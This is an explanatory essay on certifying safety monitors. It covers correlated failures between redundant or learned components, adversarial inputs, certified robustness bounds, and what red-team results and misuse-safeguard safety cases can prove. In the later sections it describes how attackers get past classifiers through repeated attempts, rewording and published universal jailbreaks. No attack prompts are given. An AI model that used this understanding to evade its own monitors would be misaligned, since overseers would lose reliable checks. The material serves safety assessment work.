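Butler and Finelli calculated how much can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. In their example, three teams separately write the same control program, and the system follows the majority of the three versions. Each version fails on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), and the system processes one input a second. The majority is wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the chance of that is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per input. Over the 3,600 inputs in an hour, the chance is about 1 in 100 million.

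If the versions don't fail independently, the chance of system failure in an hour could be as high as about 1 in 100, assuming that one failing version is enough to bring the system down. With a majority vote, the system fails only if two versions fail, so the worst case is about 1 in 200. This is still 500,000 times the figure for independent versions.

Testing cannot show which figure is right. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they saw none and took that as proof of independence, they would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the joint failure rate, which takes as long as testing a single program to the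 same level. Experiments can therefore disprove independence when joint failures are common, but not confirm it when they are rare.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

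Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. The excess was far greater for larger groups. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

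Different training did not prevent shared mistakes, since the common faults the researchers had analysed all involved students from both universities. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. The student with the most real-time programming experience also made several of the same mistakes as others.

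Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same result with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the agents the same specification and tested the 48 versions that passed the initial screening. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

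Redundancy still helped. On average, a single AI-written version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible trios had no failures. But if the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failures by a factor of several hundred.

### Why separate designs fail together

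Some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee turned this observation into a probability model in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, apply the model to reactor protection systems. They divide demands into types. If fᵢ is the share of demands of type i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the chances that each of two components fails on that type, then

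P(both fail) = Σ fᵢ · aᵢ · bᵢ = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the types that are hard for one component also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose a car's controller and its monitor both have trouble when the sun is low.

| Situation | Share of situations | Controller makes a dangerous error | Monitor would miss it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
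| Low sun | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Average | | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 1.2 in a million, but the true figure is 1 in 10,000, more than 80 times higher. The two components fail independently within each row, but a controller mistake is a sign that the sun is probably low, and therefore that the monitor is probably less reliable too.

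By the same formula, joint failures can also be rarer than they would be if the components failed independently. If the monitor were weak in rain instead of low sun, and it rained in 1% of situations, none of them with low sun, the chance of a joint failure would be about a sixth of the product of the two average failure rates, assuming those averages stayed the same. Engineers gain more from choosing components with different weaknesses than from having different people build them.

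The components fail independently if at least one of them is equally likely to fail on every type of demand. This is rarely true of a camera network, and an assessor often knows only a program's overall failure rate. For that case, Bishop and colleagues calculate a cautious bound by assigning as many of the program's failures as possible to the demands on which the other component is weakest. In the example, the assessor would assume that all the controller's errors happen in low sun, where the monitor misses a tenth of them. The bound is 0.0011 × 0.1, or 0.00011, which is close to the true figure. To use this method, though, the assessor must know the monitor's miss rate in each condition and must have thought of low sun as a condition.

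### Monitors that resemble what they guard

A learned monitor may have much more in common with the system it guards than two students have with each other. Developers may train both on the same data or build both from the same language model. A request classifier built from the model it protects could fail to recognise a dangerous chemistry question for the same reason that the model answers it.

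Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and its monitor misses 1% of harmful requests. If these failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets past both. If the monitor instead misses half of the requests that the model complies with, 1 in 200 does, even though each component's own failure rate is still 1%.

Research on language models gives little support for the lower figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one may therefore lower the overall miss rate but make the monitor's errors overlap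 more with those of the model it watches.

Using a different type of model doesn't make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models that grade work to automatic judges of another type. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of those judges. Part of the overlap may come from the human grades, since people also disagreed about some of the work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. It found that the errors of probes on two different models were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

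Using different models makes failures somewhat more independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independence would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. This suggests that a monitor should come from a different model than the system it guards. But because the figures are for writing code, they can't be used to correct for shared failures between a particular monitor and system.

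An assessor can avoid assuming independence by testing the model and the monitor together. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests get past both, the assessor needs 30,000 such requests without a joint failure. Showing separately that each component fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests would take only 300 failure-free requests per component, but multiplying those two rates to reach 1 in 10,000 assumes independence, which the evidence contradicts.

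### A better driver with a less effective monitor

The overlap can also change over time. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) simulated a car whose neural-network controller learned to drive by trial and error. The car's safety monitor used no machine learning. It measured the distance and speed of obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor the controller did not use, and braked if the car came too close.

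The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5. They tested each stage in 2,400 scenarios, covering 150 routes at four traffic levels, with four random variations of each combination. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. If it crashed, they replayed the drive and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before the crash. The replays show whether the monitor would have prevented each crash. False alarms could not cause crashes in this test, because the monitor was used only on drives that had ended in a crash without it.

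The two safest controllers were C2 and C5. The table gives crashes per kilometre, and the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, C2 → C5 | Share prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
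| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it, because the monitor failed to prevent 40% of C5's crashes, compared with 25% of C2's. C5 had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones that the monitor could not prevent.

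An assessor who measured the monitor with C2 and assumed it would work equally well with C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels. The actual figure with the same, unchanged monitor was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Even C5 crashed about every two to three kilometres without its monitor, so the car was far from roadworthy. All five controllers also came from one course of training, and the difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can occur, but they don't claim that it is common. The possibility is enough to invalidate a safety argument that assumes a monitor's miss rate stays the same after the controller is retrained. They conclude that developers need to reassess the monitor and controller together after every change to the learned component,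 which is much more work than testing each alone.

They also ask whether the effect would be stronger if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the controller. This would reduce the hazards the monitor recognises but might leave the others unchanged. The car could still become safer overall, but the monitor's measured miss rate would become less and less informative about the accidents that remain.

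### A simple channel that may be perfect

In one kind of design, an assessor can multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two protection systems can shut down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The hard-wired backup is so simple that it may have no design faults.

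For the main system, the assessor estimates pA, the probability that it fails on a demand. For the backup, the assessor estimates pB, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is any demand on which its design would make it fail. The argument then has three steps:

1. If the backup is perfect, the two systems cannot both fail.
2. If it is imperfect, the assessor assumes the worst, which is that it fails whenever the main system does.
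3. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. A failure of the main system on a hard demand therefore does not make an imperfect backup any more likely.

The probability that both fail is thus at most pA × pB. In the difficulty model, all demands are equally hard for a perfect backup, so the covariance is zero.

The assessor must still allow for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these:

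P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · pA · pB

With C at 10⁻⁵, pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻², the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from C, so improving either system would at most halve the total. They extend the argument to monitors of systems that run continuously, where the accident rate is at most the guarded system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors.

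This argument does not work for a trained monitor. One missed detection in testing proves that the monitor is imperfect, so pB becomes 1 and the bound is no better than the guarded system's own failure rate. A monitor that catches 999 demands in 1,000 is very useful, but the formula treats it as if it caught none. Even before testing, nobody could make a good case that a pedestrian detector is perfect, because there is no written specification to check it against.

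A monitor can also fail when its code is flawless. In 1997 a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The software met its specification, but a fast roll was a poor indicator of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such an indicator works better on some demands than on others, so an assessor has to measure its reliability and cannot treat it as perfect. Learned monitors are built to recognise dangers that have no exact indicator, and most of their misses arise from the lack of one.

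### Guards without machine learning

If trained components cannot support strong claims, engineers can try to make safety depend on something else. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding trained components with "guards", monitors built and verified by conventional methods. The safety claim then depends on the guard, so the AI can be a black box.

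A conventional monitor, built without machine learning, works well when a simple measurement reveals the danger. For example, ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect that a drone has left its permitted airspace and bring it back. Developers can sometimes change the task to make such a monitor possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track so that it doesn't have to recognise other traffic.

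The main objection is that simple rules cannot recognise many hazards. A guard that brakes for obstacles ahead covers only some of the ways to crash, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Some harms involve no collision, as when robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews. A guard can recognise more hazards if it uses the AI's perception of the road, but it will then check the car's plans without accounting for any pedestrian the AI has missed.

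A guard doesn't have to identify the cause of an imminent crash to respond to it, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. But it still has to detect the obstacle in time. The lidar monitor in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues was a conventional guard of this type, though a basic one, and it failed to prevent between a quarter and nearly half of the crashes.

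Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred design is layered, like the protection of a nuclear plant. A second AI system, built differently from the first, looks for danger and responds early and gently. A conventional guard behind it brakes hard if both fail. They call it naive to multiply the two AI systems' failure rates (to get 10⁻⁸ from two rates of 10⁻⁴, for example) because nobody can verify that the systems fail independently. The second system only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept, and the safety claim still depends on the guard.

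That division of labour avoids the independence assumption only if the guard is close to perfect. Otherwise the AI layers will filter out the easy cases, as C5 did, and the guard's miss rate on the remaining cases may be much higher than in its own tests.

Language models often have no conventional guard available. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking a system built around such a model is likely to involve more AI, although ordinary software can check some tasks. They call for research on checkers, including AI ones, that work differently from the systems they watch and demonstrably fail less often. But greater overall reliability would not be enough. A checker that catches 99.9% of harmful answers in a general test could still miss most of the few that a well-trained model produces, and only a test on that model's own harmful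 answers would reveal this.

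## What does an adversary do to a failure rate?

Testing a monitor on the guarded model's own harmful answers doesn't account for people who try to get past the monitor. Every failure rate so far has been an average over demands that arrive by chance, but an adversary looks for the demands the monitor misses and sends those.

### Average case and worst case

The PFD, Σ P(x) · F(x), stays small as long as the missed demands are rare in the operational profile P(x). But an opponent who knows one missed demand can send it every time, which raises the miss rate to 100%. In the worst case, a monitor that misses one demand in a billion is no better than one that misses one in a hundred.

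Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, applies the same distinction to small changes in an input. Worst-case research looks for any change of a given size that makes a model fail. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Probabilistic research measures the share of random changes that make the model fail. If one in a million random changes to a photograph makes a detector miss a pedestrian, the detector's probabilistic robustness on that photograph is 99.9999%, but it is not robust in the worst-case sense.

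Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. A safety monitor that somebody wants to defeat needs both.

### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose a screening classifier misses 1 harmful request in 10,000, and an opponent makes n independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for 30,000. This is the failure-free rule seen from the other side. The number of clean tests that gives an assessor 95% confidence in a bound is also the number of attempts that gives an opponent a 95% chance of beating a monitor with exactly that miss rate. At one automated attempt a second, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours.

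Against a frozen monitor, the opponent can then repeat the successful request at will, or publish it.

The 63% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. An opponent who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. An opponent who wants a particular piece of information may never succeed if the monitor's misses all concern other subjects. The average miss rate therefore does not set an upper or lower limit on the work an opponent has to do.

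Opponents also change the average itself. Suppose developers measure 0.9 misses per 10,000 ordinary demands, but in service 0.1% of demands come from opponents who succeed half the time. The overall rate is

0.999 × 0.00009 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00059

or 5.9 in 10,000, more than six times the measured rate. Opponents send one demand in a thousand and cause 85% of the misses. Halving the miss rate on ordinary demands would lower the total only to about 5.4 in 10,000.

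| Share of demands from opponents | Misses per 10,000 demands | Band, for low demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | SIL 4 |
| 0.01% | 1.4 | SIL 3 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | SIL 3 |
| 1% | 51 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 501 | SIL 1 |

Opponents become more common when a monitor is easy to beat, so an assessor cannot measure their share in service like the share of driving at night, which does not depend on how well a car's sensors work in the dark. If someone publishes a request that works, others copy it. If the developers block it, some opponents give up or move to another service. Last month's share therefore reflects last month's monitor and what people then knew about it.

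*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) leaves attackers out of its method because their behaviour is hard to predict with a probability distribution. An assessor can avoid predicting what share of demands will come from attackers by claiming only that the PFD is at most 0.5, the attackers' success rate. But that claim is too weak for SIL 1, and the success rate is no more stable than the share.

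### Leaving adversarial inputs out

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial inputs should count in certification. Their positions lead to different claims.

| Position | What an assessor can certify | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them if there is no adversary | A PFD for ordinary demands | Every attack |
| Count them as often as they occur in service | A PFD that includes natural disturbances | Opponents who choose their inputs |
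| Prove a bound over a stated set of changes | No failure within that set, for some share of demands | Other changes, and demands without a proof |

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues for ignoring adversarial examples where nobody is attacking, because someone has to construct them carefully and they hardly ever arise by chance. This is reasonable for a monitor that reads sensors inside a locked plant. The assessor can certify an ordinary PFD on the condition that no opponent can influence the inputs.

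That condition needs evidence too. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that risk assessment under IEC 61508 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it also has a clause on malicious inputs. A public request classifier cannot meet the condition, because its demands are harmful requests and many of the people who send them want it to fail. Demands on a car's monitor come mostly from traffic and weather, but anyone can also create one by altering a road sign.

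When there is an adversary, Valentin recommends hiding the model's weights and training data and preventing access to its sensors. This stops the most powerful attacks, which use the weights. Other attacks only require sending inputs and seeing the verdicts, which Valentin acknowledges is very hard to prevent without severely restricting access. A public service has to accept inputs from strangers, so secrecy only partly protects it.

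### Counting them in proportion

Zhao, Huang and colleagues call an adversarial example "operational" if it has a relatively high chance of occurring in service. A realistic photograph of a camel on a Norwegian motorway would not qualify, because cars there will hardly ever encounter a camel, so testers should spend their time on more likely inputs.

Their method starts by estimating the operational profile. Testers then choose examples that are common in service and likely to be close to a failure, and search around each one for natural-looking variations that the model gets wrong. Developers retrain the model on these variations, reassess its reliability and repeat the process until it meets the target. The 2021 paper describes a plan and reports no experiments. The cell-based method that Zhao and colleagues published the same year also weights by the operational profile. *Micro Operational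 Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) replaced the set of possible attacks in the usual definition of robustness with the set of inputs in a usage scenario.

This position fits functional safety well because it produces a PFD. If dirt on a lens causes a miss once in a million demands, it adds one in a million to the PFD. But the method requires a known P(x), and an opponent chooses P(x). In the example where 0.1% of demands come from opponents, a developer who used this method would have reported 0.9 misses in 10,000.

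### Proving a bound

Developers can instead try to prove that no change from a stated set makes the monitor fail. The set usually contains every input within some distance ε of a given one. A monitor is certified at input x if it gives the same verdict on every x′ with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

It then makes no difference how many opponents there are or how often they try, as long as they stay within the set.

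One way to prove this is to limit how fast the monitor's score can change. Suppose a positive score f(x) means "danger" and a negative score means "clear". If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the verdict stays the same within a radius of |f(x)| / K around x. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that developers can calculate K by multiplying the limits for the network's layers, but the result can be far too high. If the limit for each of ten layers is twice what it needs to be, K is 1,024 times too high and the certified radius is 1,024 times too small.

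Hu and colleagues therefore built a network largely from operations that preserve distances, which keeps the limits tight. It has one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way within a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

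A radius of 1 is small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each value between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.0026, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and shifts every value there by 0.5 is a change of length 8.7, so the proof does not cover it.

Randomized smoothing is another method, and it works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the majority verdict. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains how this turns a probability under noise into a guarantee for every input within a certain distance. For noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, the radius is

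σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Developers have to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee has a confidence level. If all of 200 noisy copies get the same verdict, p is at least 0.985 with 95% confidence. With σ at 0.25, the radius is then 0.54.

Certified accuracy drops quickly as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10. One older method certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3, with distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes. The same method certified about 10% for a classifier not trained on noisy images. A classifier that gave every image the same label would also get about 10% right, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

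For a safety monitor, the share of demands without a certificate is an upper bound on the miss rate under attack. A monitor with a certified accuracy of 69.8% on its demands would have a bound of 0.30, three times the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows. This bound applies only if attackers start from a typical demand and can alter it only slightly. An attacker who can also choose the starting demand will choose one without a certificate.

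The true miss rate may be much lower than the certified bound. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a learned monitor that looks for attacks on computer networks. In every test, measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from different denominators, since the measured figure covers only inputs that the monitor classified correctly before the attack. A stronger attack might also have lowered the measured figure, because testing particular attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

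Some tools search for either a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 of them in July. Each task gave the tools a network, a set of permitted inputs, a required property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". One difficulty is that many tools don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic. When an input is very close to the boundary between two verdicts, whether it is a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network. A proof about the network may therefore not fully cover the program installed in a car.

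In 2022, Valentin advised against making formal proofs a certification requirement, partly because the networks that tools could then verify were 10 to 1,000 times smaller than those in normal use. The billion-parameter networks of Hu and colleagues weaken that objection, although developers have to design such networks for certification from the start. Valentin also objected that distance in pixel values, though convenient for proofs, describes neither natural changes nor what attackers do, and this objection still holds. A similar measure for text would work even less well, because rewording a request can change almost every character and leave the meaning intact. Yet tests by Angell and colleagues showed that rewording alone can make a harmful answer far more likely.

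### What a failed attack shows

Without a proof that covers rewording, language model developers rely on red teams, which are people or programs that try to break a safeguard for them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much an assessor should learn when a red team finds nothing.

The assessor compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable harm rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s. A run of n independent tests without harm multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

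Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 entries. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a run with no failures gives Λ₀ = 0.77. An assessor who thought the two rates equally likely would then lower the probability of the unacceptable one from 50% to 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same result would lower it to 7%.

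Solving for n gives the number of tests needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The table assumes that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

| Unacceptable rate | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
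| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives τ from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start even, the clean result has to cut those odds by a factor of 100 to justify release.

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that a single result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

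Real benchmarks provide less evidence than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on the same template. If prompts come in families of m and results within a family have correlation ρ, n prompts provide roughly as much evidence as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

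Kaur also finds that, at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful output. An assessor would expect about five harmful outputs at that rate, so seeing only one also favours the safer hypothesis. Against an adversary, though, a single failure that the red team can reproduce proves that there is a way through, which a clean benchmark can't rule out.

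### Why success rate is the wrong measure

A skilled red team does not draw prompts at random. It adapts each attempt to the result of the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

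(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Success against unsafe systems (q₁) | Success against acceptable systems (q₀) | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divided by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divided by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None |

All three red teams have the same success rate against unsafe systems, but their failures differ greatly in how strongly they suggest that a system is acceptable. When a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones fails, it was most likely unlucky. Failure by a team that can rarely break an acceptable system is much stronger evidence. One failed campaign by the team in the top row provides as much evidence about a rate of 1 in 1,000 as about 4,400 clean prompts in a passive benchmark.

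A developer can estimate q₁ by testing the red team on a system with a known weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. An upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, but even that would be hard to justify for learned monitors.

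Testers also have to distinguish attacks that the monitor blocked from tests that didn't run properly. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a timeout or an undelivered message does not show that the target resisted. If 40 of 100 independent attacks never reached the monitor and it blocked the other 60, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, not the 3% that counting all 100 would give.

Even a well-run campaign covers only the attacks that the team thought of. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks represent them.

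Given unlimited time, a strong red team might break every learned monitor, whether acceptable or not. Both q₁ and q₀ would then be close to 100%, and the team's success or failure would no longer distinguish acceptable monitors from unacceptable ones, although the time it needed to break them still might.

### Arguing from the attacker's effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, base an argument on how long it takes to get past safeguards. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include training to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. Clymer and colleagues accept that people can get past these safeguards, and try to show that doing so takes more time than most would be willing to spend.

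The developer estimates the risk in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents a route to the harm.
2. Members of a red team, paid for each success, try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each member gets through and how long it takes.
3. A separate test measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time.
4. An "uplift model" converts the total time into expected harm.

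In the model, a is the number of attempts to cause harm each year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds is p(t), and f(t) is the distribution of the time people are willing to invest. Then

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards delay an adversary who would otherwise reach a given chance of success after r requests. The delay is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The developer recalculates the risk with this delay and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

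Suppose ten people a year consider an attempt that takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant and succeeds one time in ten. If 30% of them would spend 20 days, the expected number of successes is 0.3 a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days and only 2% would spend 80, the expected number falls to 0.02 a year.

The monitor's miss rate still matters, but so does the time and effort each attempt takes. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, an opponent making one independent attempt a minute needs about a week on average to get one past the monitor. If the developer bans each account after ten blocked requests, and opening another takes a day, the average rises to almost three years.

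But one attacker's work can help all the others. A universal jailbreak gets the model to answer any blocked request in full, and once somebody publishes one, the time others need to get past the safeguards may fall almost to zero. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to face a much larger pool of people after release, so the developer they describe keeps the red team working, pays outsiders for reports and updates the safeguards every day. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

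Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. But the three-month figure depends on example settings, and they call the uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that publishing the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. This seems optimistic, for the same reason that the opponents' share of demands is unstable. A cautious developer would assume that attempts increase after publication.

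The argument covers novices with less than $30,000, and it requires a red team more capable than those novices. It also depends on the harm taking weeks or months to carry out. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests or a few days. The argument would not help with a car's monitor, because one altered road sign could cause a crash before anyone had time to respond.

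Daily updates also conflict with measuring a failure rate, which requires a frozen monitor. If a classifier receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, each version faces only about 1,000 demands before it is replaced. Even with no misses, that supports a PFD no lower than 0.003 with 95% confidence. Freezing the classifier for a month could support a PFD 30 times lower, but newly published attacks would keep working in the meantime.

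## What can be certified when the number cannot be shown?

A classifier that changes every day never faces enough demands to support a strong claim about its probability of failure on demand. Self-driving software has a similar problem, because its targets are so strict that testing against them would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. In these cases engineers can claim less for the monitor, limit its use at first, set out the whole argument for its safety, or replace it with a monitor that follows a written rule.

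### A weaker claim for the monitor

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for one argument based on the quality of the software's development and another based on independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the systems running this software usually have moderate reliability targets, because each is only one of several layers of protection in a plant.

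Engineers can treat a learned monitor the same way. Suppose a camera-based monitor stops a factory robot when it detects a person in the robot's work area. People walk in about ten times a year, and the factory will accept one serious accident in 1,000 years. If every miss caused an accident, the monitor alone would need a PFD of 1 in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 30,000 test entries without a miss.

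The engineers instead put up a fence with a locked gate, which cuts entries to one every two years. They also add a pressure mat that stops the robot when someone steps on it. The mat fails on 1 in 100 entries overall, but in case something defeats both devices at once, the engineers assume that it fails on 1 in 10 of the entries the camera misses. Then

accidents per year = 0.5 × PFD of the monitor × 0.1

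This stays within the target if the monitor's PFD is below 0.02. Showing that takes only 150 test entries without a miss, or about 315 if the test allows two misses.

The rest of the risk reduction now depends on the fence and the mat, which need their own evidence. If workers prop the gate open and entries return to ten a year, the accident rate rises to one in 50 years, even though the monitor performs as certified.

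Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the nuclear regulator, recommends analysing the whole system before its AI component. It suggests assuring the wider system when it can accept or accommodate the AI's uncertain reliability. This works well in a factory, where a pressure mat can detect a person by weight alone. A request classifier has no equally simple safeguard to back it up. Identity checks and account bans can reduce the number of attempts, but they don't detect a harmful request the classifier has missed.

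### Staged deployment

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also change the question, asking how likely a system is to get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap. An operator starts on a small scale, and each period without a mishap justifies operating for longer or on a larger scale. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

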